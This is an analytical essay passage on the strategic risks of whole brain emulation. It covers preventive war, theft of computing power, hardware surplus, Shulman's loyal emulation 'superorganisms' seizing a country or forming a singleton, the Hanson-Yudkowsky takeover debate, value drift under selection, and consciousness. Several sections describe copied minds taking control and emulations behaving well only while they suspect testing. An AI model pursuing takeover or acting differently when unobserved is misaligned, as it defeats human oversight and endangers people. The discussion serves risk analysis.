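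A state that expects to fall far behind may prefer to fight while it still has a chance, which scholars of international relations call preventive war. Suppose two states disagree over something worth 100 to each of them, and a war would inflict losses of 20 on each side. Today they have equal chances of winning, so fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. Once the leading state's emulations have multiplied, its rival's chance of winning falls to 5 percent. Fighting is then worth 5 − 20 = −15 to the rival, which would have to accept whatever the leader demanded. Both states would be better off if the leader promised now to leave its rival a share worth at least 30, but the rival has little reason to believe a promise that the leader could break a year later without penalty.

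The outcome depends heavily on how much damage a war would do. If the damage to each side were 60, fighting now would be worth −10, and the weaker state would do better to wait even if it expected to lose everything in dispute. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, so a state has little reason to attack a nuclear-armed leader that it expects to retaliate. If the weaker state also has nuclear weapons, it has less to fear from falling behind. Emulation could undermine this restraint if thousands of fast emulated researchers found a way to track missile submarines or to stop missiles in flight. A state that expected this would have a reason to act while its own weapons were still a deterrent.

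States have responded to rivals' nuclear programs with both restraint and attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its four years of nuclear monopoly, although some Americans urged it to. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed would supply material for a bomb. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the target was a single site. An early emulation project might be a similar target for bombing, because each emulation would need tens of thousands of chips in one place. Bombing would destroy the chips, but the owner could keep copies of the emulation elsewhere and start again with new hardware.

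### Emulation cities as targets

An attack would do more damage if most emulations ran in a few places. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, raises this worry in *Scientific American* about the giant cities described in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Such cities would also give rivals a strong incentive to strike first, since a few bombs could destroy a whole workforce before it could respond.

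Hanson expects the crowding because of signal delay. Emulations would mostly meet in virtual reality, which works well only if signals between them arrive without a noticeable lag. At normal human speed, two people can meet this way from opposite sides of the Earth. A mind running 16 times faster would notice a lag 16 times shorter, so Hanson puts the maximum distance at about 1,000 kilometres. At 256 times normal speed, the maximum would be about 60 kilometres. The fastest emulations would therefore pay for space in the middle of a city, with slower ones around them.

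Early emulations would have much less reason to crowd together. By Hanson's figures, at their likely top speed of about five times human speed, they could be about 3,000 kilometres apart and still meet comfortably. A government could spread them over dozens of data centres on one continent. The chips running a single emulation would still have to be close together, so each data centre would be a target, but none would hold every emulation.

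Backups would also help. Hanson suggests that most emulations might be copies of about 300 people. At 3 petabytes each, one copy of every original would take about 900 petabytes, which a government could store in several well-protected places. Restored copies would lack everything the destroyed ones had learned since the backup. They would also need new chips, which could be very scarce after an attack on the cities where most chips had been.

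Governments could order operators to spread out their data centres even when fast emulations wanted to be close together. This would slow work between sites, so a country that did it would lose some business to any rival that did not. Spreading out would be easier if states agreed to do it together.

The scale of the catastrophe would depend on who lived outside the cities. If emulations had replaced biological people, a war that destroyed every emulation could end civilisation. If billions of biological people still lived elsewhere, they could survive, though many might die if their economy depended on emulated workers.

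### Stolen computers as stolen workers

Eckersley and Sandberg frame security as a question of property rights in CPU cycles, meaning whether a processor's owner can stop others from using it. Someone who takes over an ordinary data centre can read files, mine cryptocurrency or shut the machines down. If emulation worked, an attacker could also load their own emulations onto the machines and put them to work.

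A state that took over a rival's computer chips could use them to run emulations already loyal to it, whereas the people of a captured city may refuse to work or may fight back. Suppose two states each have enough chips for 1,000 emulations. If one bombs 30 percent of the other's chips, it leads by 1,000 to 700. If it takes them over instead, it leads by 1,300 to 700 and can set the extra 300 emulations to work on the next break-in. Where attacks usually succeed, a small early advantage could grow quickly.

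A state could use stolen chips directly to run emulated hackers, planners and codebreakers, because these jobs need only computers. Emulated combat soldiers would also need drones or other machines to control. For example, a state that captured a data centre would gain pilots at once, but it would still have to build or capture the aircraft. Hanson guesses that emulations would do about 20 percent of their work in physical bodies.

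An attacker could also steal the emulation itself. Nigel Seel, whom Prisco quotes, compares a scanned mind to money in a bank, which is also stored electronically and not always kept safe. Hanson expects people to be obsessed with mind theft, because a thief could torture or interrogate the copy, or make it compete with its owner. A state that stole a copy of a rival's general could question it about war plans, then reset it and try again. A copy of a weapons designer would come with decades of experience. One remedy Hanson describes is that some people would let anyone copy them with few restrictions, which would make stealing other workers less worthwhile.

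Three practical obstacles make theft harder than the comparison with money suggests:

- **Distance.** All the chips running an emulation have to exchange results every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. Light in optical fibre travels about 20 kilometres in that time. If a thief combined hacked computers 2,000 kilometres apart, the emulation would run at less than a hundredth of normal speed. A useful theft would therefore mean taking over most of a large data centre.
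- **Detection.** The owner would notice if 20,000 chips stopped doing their usual work, and could cut the power. An attacker would have to hide what it was doing or keep the owner locked out.
- **Price.** The 2026 memo puts the cost of running one emulation at about $40,000 an hour, at a rental price of $2 per chip. It would do one to five hours of human work in that time, and a senior professional costs about $200 an hour. At these prices, a thief who wanted money would do better to rent out the chips than to run a worker on them.

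The price of an emulation would matter less to a government that needed people it could trust with secret work. It would also fall as chips improved. If it fell by a factor of 40 to 200, an emulation would cost the same as a human professional, and stealing computers would then be a practical way to gain a workforce.

### If owners can secure their computers

Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing power. The size of a state's emulated workforce would then depend on the chips it had made or bought. A weaker state could keep its own chips and trade with stronger ones, much as small countries do now. Even a brilliant team of emulated hackers would gain its owner little, because there would be no computers it could break into.

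The motive for preventive war would remain, however. Good security would not stop a bomb from hitting a data centre or a leading state from outgrowing its rivals by building more chips. Security could also make rivals more nervous, because they could not see what a well-protected data centre was running. They could still estimate the maximum number of emulations from the size of the building and its power lines, which satellites can photograph. A building with 100,000 H100-equivalents, for example, could hold about five emulations if each needed 20,000. That estimate would be too low if the owner had secretly found a way to run emulations on far less hardware.

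### If they cannot

If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, attackers could capture any state's emulated workforce. The first state to attack would take chips from its victim, so waiting would be dangerous even for a state that wanted peace. This would be a Type 2a vulnerability in Bostrom's scheme.

States could protect themselves by disconnecting their data centres from outside networks. An isolated group of emulations could still do research or plan a campaign, but it could not easily pilot drones, trade or respond to events, so its owner would lose much of the benefit. A spy or a tampered chip could also get past the isolation.

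If software defences failed to stop a theft, a state might use force. It could bomb the data centre that the attack came from, or destroy its own captured machines before the enemy could use them. Either choice would turn an intrusion into a physical conflict. Attackers often route their work through computers in other countries, so the victim might bomb a state that had nothing to do with the attack. A government with 30 percent of its workforce changing sides might feel it had no time to investigate.

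Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing emulation technology makes it safer if computers are secure, but may make it more dangerous if they are not. If computers are insecure, anyone who could break into a data centre could also run the published software there.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Eckersley and Sandberg wrote in 2014, before AI systems could do much to find and exploit software flaws on their own. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists an "overall attacker advantage", inherent vulnerabilities, the ease of copying capabilities and the difficulty of quickly identifying attackers among the features of cyber conflict. These support the more dangerous branch of Eckersley and Sandberg's argument. Other features on the list support the safer branch. Cyber capabilities tend to have low-impact, reversible effects, and people can change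 cyberspace because they built it.

AI has recently helped both defenders and attackers of computer systems. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems found most of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired more than half of them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its AI model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. A few of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic found and closed the accounts.

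Neither case settles whether attackers or defenders gain more. The contest tested repairs in prepared software, whereas real defenders must also install them on every machine, including old ones that nobody maintains. The spying campaign shows that AI can do much of an attacker's work, but those attackers wanted information. To steal a workforce, attackers would have to hold a large data centre for days or months while its owner tried to get it back, and an advantage in breaking in briefly may not help them do that. The owner can enter the building and shut off the power, which is some reason to think that Eckersley and Sandberg's more hopeful view could be right for computing power even if secrets remain easy to steal.

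The order in which emulation and capable non-human AI arrive also matters. A contributor to the Orion's Arm thread argues that matters might get worse if the AI comes first, because it could probably hack or enslave an emulation easily. Such an AI might instead protect emulations if their owners controlled it. In either case, the balance between attack and defence would depend much more on AI than on emulated hackers.

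States already have a reason to steal computing power, because they can use it to run AI. The 2026 memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Emulation would give a state more reason to steal computing power mainly if it wanted a particular person's skills or loyalty.

### Hardware surplus and the case for an early start

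A state's first emulation would alarm its rivals more if there were already enough computers to run millions of copies. According to the 2026 memo's forecast, the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, that would be enough for 2,000 emulations. If the stock were 1,000 times larger when emulation first worked, it would be enough to run 2 million at once.

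Slower computers would make emulation's effects more gradual. If all the world's AI chips could run only 2,000 emulations, a state that somehow controlled every chip would have the staff of a large research institute. To get many more, it would have to build more chips, which would give its rivals time to notice, negotiate or catch up. If the chips could run 2 million, the state would have a workforce larger than the active-duty US armed forces as soon as it could copy the files and clear the computers of other work.

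The example makes several large assumptions:

- The figure of 40 million comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, and is a forecast, not a count.
- Every chip runs emulations. If owners set aside only 1 percent of them, the totals fall to 20 and 20,000.
- Each emulation needs 20,000 H100-equivalents. The memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 would give 1,000 to 4,000 emulations on the smaller stock and 1 million to 4 million on the larger one. The detailed calculation is in an appendix that the memo's author describes as less polished and mostly written by Claude.
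- Memory grows as fast as processing speed, because an emulation's size in memory determines how many chips it needs.
- Chips become much more efficient. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 40 billion of them would need about 28 terawatts, roughly eight times the world's average electricity output.

At the growth rate in the forecast, a thousandfold increase would take about eight years. If the stock doubled only every two years, it would take about twenty. Engineers could achieve the same result without any new chips if better software cut the computation an emulation needs to a thousandth. The memo cites a central estimate that the brain's mental work might take roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic in a detailed simulation, but expresses doubt that anyone could compress an emulation that far and preserve the person's long-term behaviour. If they could, the transition might be abrupt even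 if it started early.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) studies how the surplus depends on which technology comes last. Sandberg's model treats emulation as possible once a project can afford enough computing power, scan a human brain, and understand neuroscience well enough to turn the scan into a working program. He drew possible dates for each step at random 100,000 times and recorded which came last.

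| Last step to succeed | Share of runs | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% | Small animal emulations give plenty of warning, and $1 million buys at most one human emulation |
| Scanning | 8% | People may make many copies from only a few brains, and the surplus can be very large |
| Neuroscience | 35% | A breakthrough may come suddenly after years of apparent failure, and the surplus can be very large |

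Sandberg chose $1 million because he thinks emulations would begin to compete with human workers at about that price. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the most common results were fewer than 1,000 emulations for $1 million, but in a quarter of those runs the number reached several billion. He is unsure how seriously to take these extreme results. He also warns that the model largely combines his own guesses. When he used different data on computer prices, the share of runs in which computing power came last fell from 56 to 32 percent.

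Scanning and neuroscience are far from ready, but enough chips already exist to run an emulation if the 2026 estimate of computing needs is roughly right. Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First* starts from a similar premise, that computers will be ready before models of the brain. Each year of delay in those other fields therefore adds to the surplus of computing power. For now the surplus is small in money terms, since $1 million would pay for only about 25 hours of one emulation at current rental prices.

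But an early start would give governments less time to secure their computers, agree on inspections or decide who may run emulations, and Eckersley and Sandberg themselves think that security is central to the risk. Arriving ten years sooner could be worse if computer security would have improved greatly in that time. The case for speed is strongest if chips are improving quickly and security is not.

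### Scanning brains before understanding them

Eckersley and Sandberg's claim about scanning is about how many different emulations exist at first. If many brains had already been scanned when neuroscientists learned how to run the scans as emulations, many different emulations could start at about the same time. If scanning came last, nearly all the early emulations might come from the first successful scan. A state that controlled the only usable scan would have a head start, and its rivals might fight to prevent that. If there were many scans in several countries, states would have less to gain from destroying or stealing any one of them.

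Who is scanned would matter most if only a few people were scanned. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues that the first emulation would begin with the original person's values and personality, so whoever makes it should choose that person very carefully. With a larger starting group, any one bad choice would matter less, but the group would also be more likely to include someone dangerous.

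Early scanning would probably not produce a large or varied group. Even at the optimistic rate of one brain a year, ten years would yield only ten people. Those scans might also be useless, because scientists who do not yet understand the brain may fail to record some chemical detail that an emulation needs, and they could not go back for it because scanning destroys the brain. Competition could then narrow the group further. Hanson expects firms to make most of their copies from a few hundred unusually productive people, however many others they could choose from.

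The advice to scan first also conflicts with the aim of a gradual start. Scanning first would make neuroscience the last step, and in Sandberg's model a breakthrough can then come with little warning and a very large hardware surplus. States might have scans of many different people ready to run, but also enough computers to run millions of copies before their rivals could respond. This may be part of why Eckersley and Sandberg call their prediction about scanning weaker and more dependent on the scenario than their prediction about timing.

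## How one group of copies could take control

A large workforce of emulations would give its owner little power if they quarrelled, quit or worked for themselves. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour emulations that do none of these things. He borrows the word "superorganism" from biology, where it describes insect colonies whose workers will die for the nest. An emulation superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. His argument runs:

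1. People can copy an emulation cheaply, and each copy starts with the same skills and loyalties.
2. A group can test many copies, keep the best and delete the rest.
3. This makes the group much more productive, but only if its members accept deletion.
4. Groups whose members accept deletion will therefore outgrow the others.

### What a group gains from deletion

People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A group could save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. The overall gain would depend on how much of the work comes in short pieces. If the method tripled output on tasks that fill a fifth of working time, total output would rise by only about 15 percent.

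He expects training to achieve more. A group could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but the group could delete the failures and make unlimited copies of a rare success. Early emulations would be too expensive for much of this. At the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour per emulation, a 160-hour course for 1,000 copies running at normal speed would cost $6.4 billion.

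Deletion would also help keep a group loyal. Its leaders could put one copy through psychological tests and staged situations, watch its software directly, and then trust every other copy of the same saved state. Experience would gradually change the copies' values, so members would agree to work for a limited time before being deleted and replaced by a fresh copy.

Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would lead them to accept being deleted while other copies of them live on. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is the continuity of a person's memories and character. In a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer the view that the person dies. But the survey asked about a copy that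 replaces the original, whereas a member of a superorganism would have to care about copies that exist alongside it. Someone who regards deletion as death might still accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do. Even a selfish person who cares equally about two future copies of herself would want them to care about each other, so she would have a reason to encourage such loyalty. None of this is strong evidence of how a copy would behave when it is about to be deleted.

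### How fast selection would work

If anyone can make more copies of a skilled emulation, people will keep copying it until its wage falls to the cost of running it. A slightly more productive group of copies can then pay more for chips, and its rivals can no longer afford the chips they need to run.

Suppose a superorganism starts as 1 percent of all emulations and grows by 10 percent a period, while its rivals grow by 5 percent. It begins with one member for every 99 rivals, and each period multiplies that ratio by 1.10/1.05, or about 1.048. It makes up half the population when (1.10/1.05)^n = 99, which happens after about 99 periods. The time this takes depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates.

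| Growth of the superorganism (rivals grow 5%) | Periods to go from 1% to half |
|---|---|
| 6% | 485 |
| 7.5% | 195 |
| 10% | 99 |
| 20% | 34 |

Halving the gap in growth rates roughly doubles the time, but the starting share matters much less. A superorganism that began as one emulation in a million and grew by 10 percent per period would need about 297 periods, only three times as long. Ninety-nine periods would take just under two years if each lasted a week, but about a century if each lasted a year, which would give governments plenty of time to respond.

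The rivals in this example also multiply, becoming about 124 times as numerous, assuming that someone builds enough chips for everyone. If the number of chips were fixed and the superorganism kept the same relative advantage, its share would rise just as fast, but each new member would replace a rival.

The example also assumes that the rivals never learn to do what the superorganism does. If they matched its growth after 20 periods, its share would stop at about 2.5 percent. If ten separate superorganisms had the same advantage, they could together make up half the population while none had more than about 5 percent. Selection could therefore make superorganisms predominant without putting any one of them in control. In his argument about markets, Shulman claims only that superorganisms of some sort would predominate.

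A government could ban mass deletion, but he thinks a country that allowed it might grow so much faster that others would abandon their bans or fall under its influence. Such a country might also accept enormous losses in a pre-emptive war, because it could replace its dead from saved copies.

### Tyranny and coordination

A superorganism could rule a country without outnumbering everyone else in it. Rulers usually depend on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order. Copies of one tested emulation could fill all these posts, and regular replacement would prevent their loyalties from shifting. Shulman imagines enough copies to assign one to each of the other residents. Those copies would have to run on far less computing power than the first emulations. If each needed 20,000 H100-equivalents, watching eight billion people this way would take about four million times the stock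 of AI chips forecast for the end of 2026.

Shulman relates this power to two dangers that Bostrom described. In one, emulations with bad values take over the world and impose those values on its future. In the other, nobody is in control, and competition slowly removes whatever does not help emulations compete, including happiness, humour and perhaps consciousness itself. Superorganisms increase the first danger by making it easier to create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. They reduce the second because a singleton could limit the competition.

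Shulman's example of unlimited competition is the settlement of space. Settlers who spent nearly everything on expanding faster would claim the most territory, but they would have little left to make anyone's life worth living. A singleton could prevent that, ban weapons of mass destruction, or enforce a liberal constitution, but the same powers would allow a permanent tyranny.

States could also use superorganisms to enforce treaties. Arms inspections are difficult partly because an inspector who sees enough to check a treaty may also learn enough to plan an attack. Shulman proposes that two distrustful states form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side. The copies would run inside a program that both states could read, and would examine the same sensor data. Each could raise the alarm independently, but only through public messages too short to hide a code. The states would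 regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved version, so that they forgot any military secrets they had seen.

Such a coalition could grow into a singleton by adding members, without any one group conquering the rest. But the scheme depends on secure computers. A state that had tampered with the chips could steal what the inspectors saw or change what they reported.

### Hanson's case for many competing groups

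In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war. But he doubts that emulations need shared values to coordinate, and notes that even people with identical values can coordinate badly. He also points out that successful organisms and organisations share values closely on a small scale and much less on a large one, so that a brain is more unified than a family and a firm is more unified than a nation.

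This pattern is only weak evidence about emulations, because no firm or nation has ever been able to copy a trained adult. Hanson also gives reasons that apply to copies. Suppose one copy spends a year learning tax law and another spends it learning chip design. It may be hard to merge them into one mind with both skills. The group would then have to either keep two versions, whose values may have drifted apart, or use a single version that is worse at both jobs. It could test each specialist for loyalty after training, as Shulman suggests, but more specialisms would require more testing. Hanson also suspects that, because evolution and culture have already made people good at working in loyal teams, pushing loyalty further would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

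He thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before being copied that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property law anyway to stop other groups from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same law within a group would cost little more. He concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's. He sees nothing to suggest that they would grow to include the whole world.

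In a discussion of the post *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, one commenter objected that the parts of a large system could stay unified by constantly exchanging information. Hanson explained that by parts evolving "independently" he meant only that nobody could perfectly predict one from the others. This is a weak condition, and as the commenter noted, a large group can survive a few rebels if they are too weak to threaten it. In the same discussion, Shulman wrote that emulation probably would not come first and that his paper explored what would follow if it did.

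Hanson's objections count more against a single worldwide superorganism than against one that seizes a country. A coup needs a loyal army and police force, and leaders might accept less skill in those jobs in return for obedience. Whether the winners could control the rest of the world would depend on how far ahead they were.

Writers on AI now disagree in a similar way. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of one mind that absorbs all others "almost certainly wrong". The 2026 talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* describes the alternative, a world of perhaps trillions of competing AI systems, as still fairly underexplored.

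### Whether the first project could take over

Hanson and Shulman had already argued about takeovers in 2008, during a blog debate between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is slang for AI improving itself so quickly that it far surpasses everyone else.

Hanson expects dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once a project with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than $1 billion. He can't imagine many ways to build one, so he doubts that the leading project would be much more than a year ahead. That project would then start selling emulations because the revenue would be irresistible, and its methods would leak. The leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he does not expect it to take over.

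Shulman thinks the leader might keep its emulations and set them to work on improving emulation. He expresses the growth of the project's knowledge as

ds/dt = h × e(s)

where s is the total research done so far, in researcher-years, and h is the amount of hardware. The efficiency e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as research accumulates. More research makes emulations cheaper, so the same chips can run more researchers.

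The outcome depends mainly on how quickly e rises with s. Suppose a project has done 10,000 researcher-years of work and can run 100,000 emulated researchers. For simplicity, assume each doubling of efficiency arrives all at once.

- If efficiency doubles whenever total research doubles, the first doubling takes 10,000 more researcher-years, or about five weeks. The project can then run 200,000 researchers, who finish the next 20,000 researcher-years in another five weeks. A one-year lead allows ten doublings, which makes emulations about 1,000 times as efficient.
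- If total research has to quadruple for efficiency to double, the first doubling takes nearly four months, the second takes seven, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. A one-year lead makes emulations only four times as efficient.

Hardware matters as much as the difficulty of the research. A project that could run only 2,000 emulations would take five years to achieve the first doubling, even in the faster case. Hanson expects large savings to be easy to find at first but quickly become hard, which is closer to the slower case. Yudkowsky saw emulations as essentially people running on different hardware, but argued that anyone able to make them a thousand times as efficient without driving them insane would also know how to make them smarter.

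Hanson also objected that the leader would give up rental income by using its researchers itself, and that anyone with money could invest in research. Shulman replied that until rivals had cheap emulations of their own, the leader would get far more research for each dollar. Hanson's objection matters more if the secret leaks within weeks than if the leader can keep it for a year. Shulman noted that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer.

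They also disagreed about governments. Shulman strongly doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. A state could scan a few loyal experts, test the copies thoroughly, and give them control of the country's data centres and military robots. Hanson replied that twins fight, that ideological movements split, and that treating a new technology as total war can cause the war people fear. Shulman did not think conflict was inevitable, but he wanted treaties backed by inspections or good reason to trust the leader. He asked how likely it was that a secret state project with a six-month lead could create a singleton. Hanson gave no number and answered that Shulman had not shown how a totalitarian world regime would arise.

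Hanson accepted that one group could gain enormous wealth if it alone made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells when computers were already cheap. A takeover therefore looks much more plausible if the breakthrough is sudden and there is a lot of spare hardware than if the first few emulations use up most of a large data centre.

### Hanson's emulation economy

*The Age of Em* describes the competitive world that Hanson expects. Once about 1,000 people were scanned to compete for jobs, and engineers found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. Emulations would work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, but they would not have to suffer hunger or physical pain.

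All the copies of one person would form a clan, and the 1,000 most productive clans would earn most of the wages. Clan members would trust each other more than relatives do today, and clans would borrow money, accept legal liability and take part in politics as units. Short-lived copies would do most of the work. A worker might make a copy in the morning to finish a task, and the copy would end or retire by the evening. Hanson thinks emulations would see a copy's end less as death than as choosing not to remember part of the day.

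Hanson therefore accepts much of what Shulman's argument depends on, including routine deletion and strong loyalty between copies. He even expects powerful central rule to be more feasible, because a leader could think faster than everyone else and put copies of themselves in trusted posts. The main difference is that he expects many clans to compete and form shifting alliances, so a clan that tried to seize power would face hundreds of others with reasons to stop it.

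Shulman pressed him on how such an economy could stay peaceful. In Shulman's example, a data centre is full of programmers copied from one person, Alice, and they all know the same programming language. When a new language replaces it, newly trained copies of another person, Bob, can do the work more cheaply, and the owner prepares to delete millions of Alices. The Alices may fight back, and other workers who expect the same fate may join them. Shulman argues that if owners can make whole clans accept deletion, a dictator can make them obedient too.

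In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson answered that many societies have accepted early death and extreme inequality without being totalitarian. Owners could fit hardware with devices to track it and shut it down, introduce new versions gradually so that rebels could not act together, or let another copy of the same person decide when to end a worker. They might also have to promise some workers a slow, cheap retirement. Not all of these methods would give a dictator what he needs, since remotely shutting down a worker who stops paying rent is much easier than making him attack his neighbours. But anyone who controlled the shutdown devices for every data centre would hold great power over the emulations inside.

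Ordinary humans could not earn wages in this economy, so they would have to live on investments, property or support from others. Hanson expects human wealth to grow fast even as its share of the total shrinks. If the economy doubled every month and human wealth doubled every two months, humans would be 64 times as rich after a year, but their share would be a sixty-fourth of what it had been. People with no savings would gain nothing from this growth. Shulman points out that even an equal division of income among everyone could leave each human with too little to live on, because emulations would be so numerous and could live on so much less.

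Hanson compares humans in this world to today's retirees, whom people rarely kill or rob. But retirees have votes and working relatives, while humans would be a small minority of slow thinkers, and emulations would probably control the police. Yudkowsky did not find it historically realistic that emulations would tolerate human owners for even a week. *The Age of Em* suggests that the era might last only a year or two of calendar time, so even a peaceful arrangement would give humans little time to prepare for whatever came next.

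### Why a faithful copy may not be safe

Emulations could be dangerous even if they started with human values, which some people hope would make them safe. Someone can want the things that humans want without wanting other people to have them, as Stalin's example shows. AI researchers call a system "aligned" with people if it reliably tries to do what is good for them, and humans are not aligned with one another in that sense. Societies have locks, courts and police because most people care much less about strangers than about themselves and their families.

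Those protections work partly because nobody is vastly stronger or faster than everyone else. Even a dictator needs thousands of people to cooperate, and eventually dies. An emulation could fill its government with copies of itself, outthink its opponents by running faster, and live as long as someone maintained its computers. A perfect copy of a selfish person would therefore be more dangerous than the original.

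Rulers want obedience and safety from their enemies as well as luxury, so a tyrant who already lived in a computer might not be satisfied with a virtual palace, even though it would cost almost nothing. In the debate volume, Shulman describes a secure ruling elite that could share future resources with everyone or keep them all. He would not be surprised if the elite kept them when doing so promised a millionfold gain. He adds that a group could start with noble aims and drift towards this position after consolidating power.

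The cruelty of past autocrats is weaker evidence of how copies would rule than it seems, because people who seize power are not a random sample. Most people have a conscience, and someone chosen for kindness might rule much better than someone who fought their way to the top. But very few people have held absolute power without seeking it, so there is little evidence about how such people would behave.

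### How an emulation's values could change

An emulation could also become a different sort of person. Even if engineers didn't understand the brain well enough to redesign it, they could use an evolutionary search. They would make many copies of an emulation with small random changes, give them difficult problems, keep those that did best and repeat the process. This would select only for performance on the tests, so a change that made a copy cleverer but less compassionate would pass as easily as one that only made it cleverer.

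Small risks would add up over many rounds of changes. If each accepted change had an independent 1 percent chance of damaging something important in the emulation's values, the chance of avoiding any damage would be 37 percent after 100 changes and 5 percent after 300. Tests that caught nine out of ten harmful changes would raise those chances to about 90 and 74 percent.

Self-editing has a similar problem, because earlier changes shape the emulation that judges each new one. Someone who had become slightly less compassionate might see no harm in becoming a little less so again. The people most willing to run these experiments might also be poor judges. They would have to accept many failed and possibly suffering copies of themselves, and the first volunteers for destructive scanning might be unusually willing to take risks.

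In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that brains are too complex for anyone to alter much, so emulations would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity. He thinks they would more likely lose some of their interest in art, sex or raising children. But losing concern for other people might be a similarly small change, and a group that wanted power could try to make it deliberately.

Shulman warns that if some changes to uploads raised productivity but risked insanity or altered values, groups that refused them could fall behind their competitors and be unable to pay for their hardware. A single owner without competitors could go more slowly, but would hold the kind of concentrated power that makes a takeover easier.

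### Tests, limits and the choice of person

An emulation could improve itself more safely by making one small change at a time and asking unmodified earlier copies to examine the result. Those copies could spend months of their own time on this before approving the change, and could restore the old version if something went wrong. A group could also stop after a modest gain in intelligence and use it to find a safer way to continue. Both approaches would fail if a less careful rival kept going, so they would require either a large lead or an agreement that states could enforce.

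Shulman recommends choosing early emulations carefully, testing them and encouraging good character. Testing a copy has advantages over interviewing a human candidate, because a team can offer it a bribe or a chance to seize power, watch its response, and try something else on a fresh copy. According to *The Age of Em*, emulations in unusual situations would often suspect a test and so behave especially well. That would help while they were unsure, but it would also make the tests less informative about what they would do once they were certain nobody could stop them.

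Relying on one exceptionally good person also means that every copy shares the same faults. If that person had a 5 percent chance of abusing absolute power, a government staffed by a million copies would still have about a 5 percent chance of becoming a tyranny, because the copies would probably go wrong together. If three different people each had that chance and all had to agree before using force, the risk would fall to about one in 8,000, provided their faults were independent, which they might not be if the same ministry had chosen all three for their loyalty. A group that needs unanimous agreement can also deadlock in an emergency.

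Governments could limit how many copies exist, how fast they run and how they may change themselves. Human inspectors would struggle to enforce these limits on emulations that think several times as fast as humans, so the inspectors would need fast assistants, which might also be emulations. Shulman's mixed inspection teams are one way to keep these assistants honest, since a copy would have to cheat in front of copies loyal to someone else.

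## Mass death or mass suffering if emulations replace people

Emulation could kill most of humanity without a war or a coup. With present methods, scanning a brain destroys it. If the resulting emulation is not conscious, or is a new person who remembers the same life, everyone who uploads dies. A whole society could die this way without anyone noticing, because faithful emulations would keep working and voting, and would tell their relatives that the procedure had gone well, just as the originals would have.

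Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks separately whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. He thinks the answers may depend on the method:

- In destructive uploading, scanning destroys the original brain, and only the emulation remains. This may be the first method to work.
- In gradual uploading, tiny devices each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and take its place, until a computer does all the brain's work.
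- In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records the brain without harming it, so the person and the emulation both exist afterwards. No technology in sight could do this.

### Whether an emulation would be conscious

People are conscious in the sense that there is something it is like to be them. They feel pain as well as reacting to injury. Nobody knows why brain activity produces experience, and no instrument can detect experience. Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on the pattern of causes and effects, so a computer with the right pattern would be conscious too.

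Chalmers thinks the functionalists are closer to the truth. He sees no difference in principle between neurons and silicon that would explain why only neurons could produce experience. His main argument imagines a woman or man whose neurons are swapped, one at a time, for parts with exactly the same inputs and outputs:

1. The person behaves just as before throughout, and keeps saying that they are conscious.
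2. Their consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade over many replacements, or remain.
3. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly, because one neuron or part of a neuron would then separate full experience from none.
4. It is unlikely to fade, because someone who had lost, say, all experience of colour would sincerely believe that nothing had changed.
5. So it most probably remains, and the finished emulation is conscious.

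The claim about fading is the easiest to doubt. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see, but they also walk into furniture, whereas the person in the thought experiment would describe a painting correctly. Nobody could observe perfect behaviour combined with half-missing experience, because observers can judge experience only by behaviour. The argument therefore depends on what seems believable. It also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything that matters in how a neuron behaves, which Chalmers grants for the sake of the argument.

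He predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly replaced brains, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. That is probably true, but people would be just as convinced if he were wrong about consciousness.

### Whether it would be the same person

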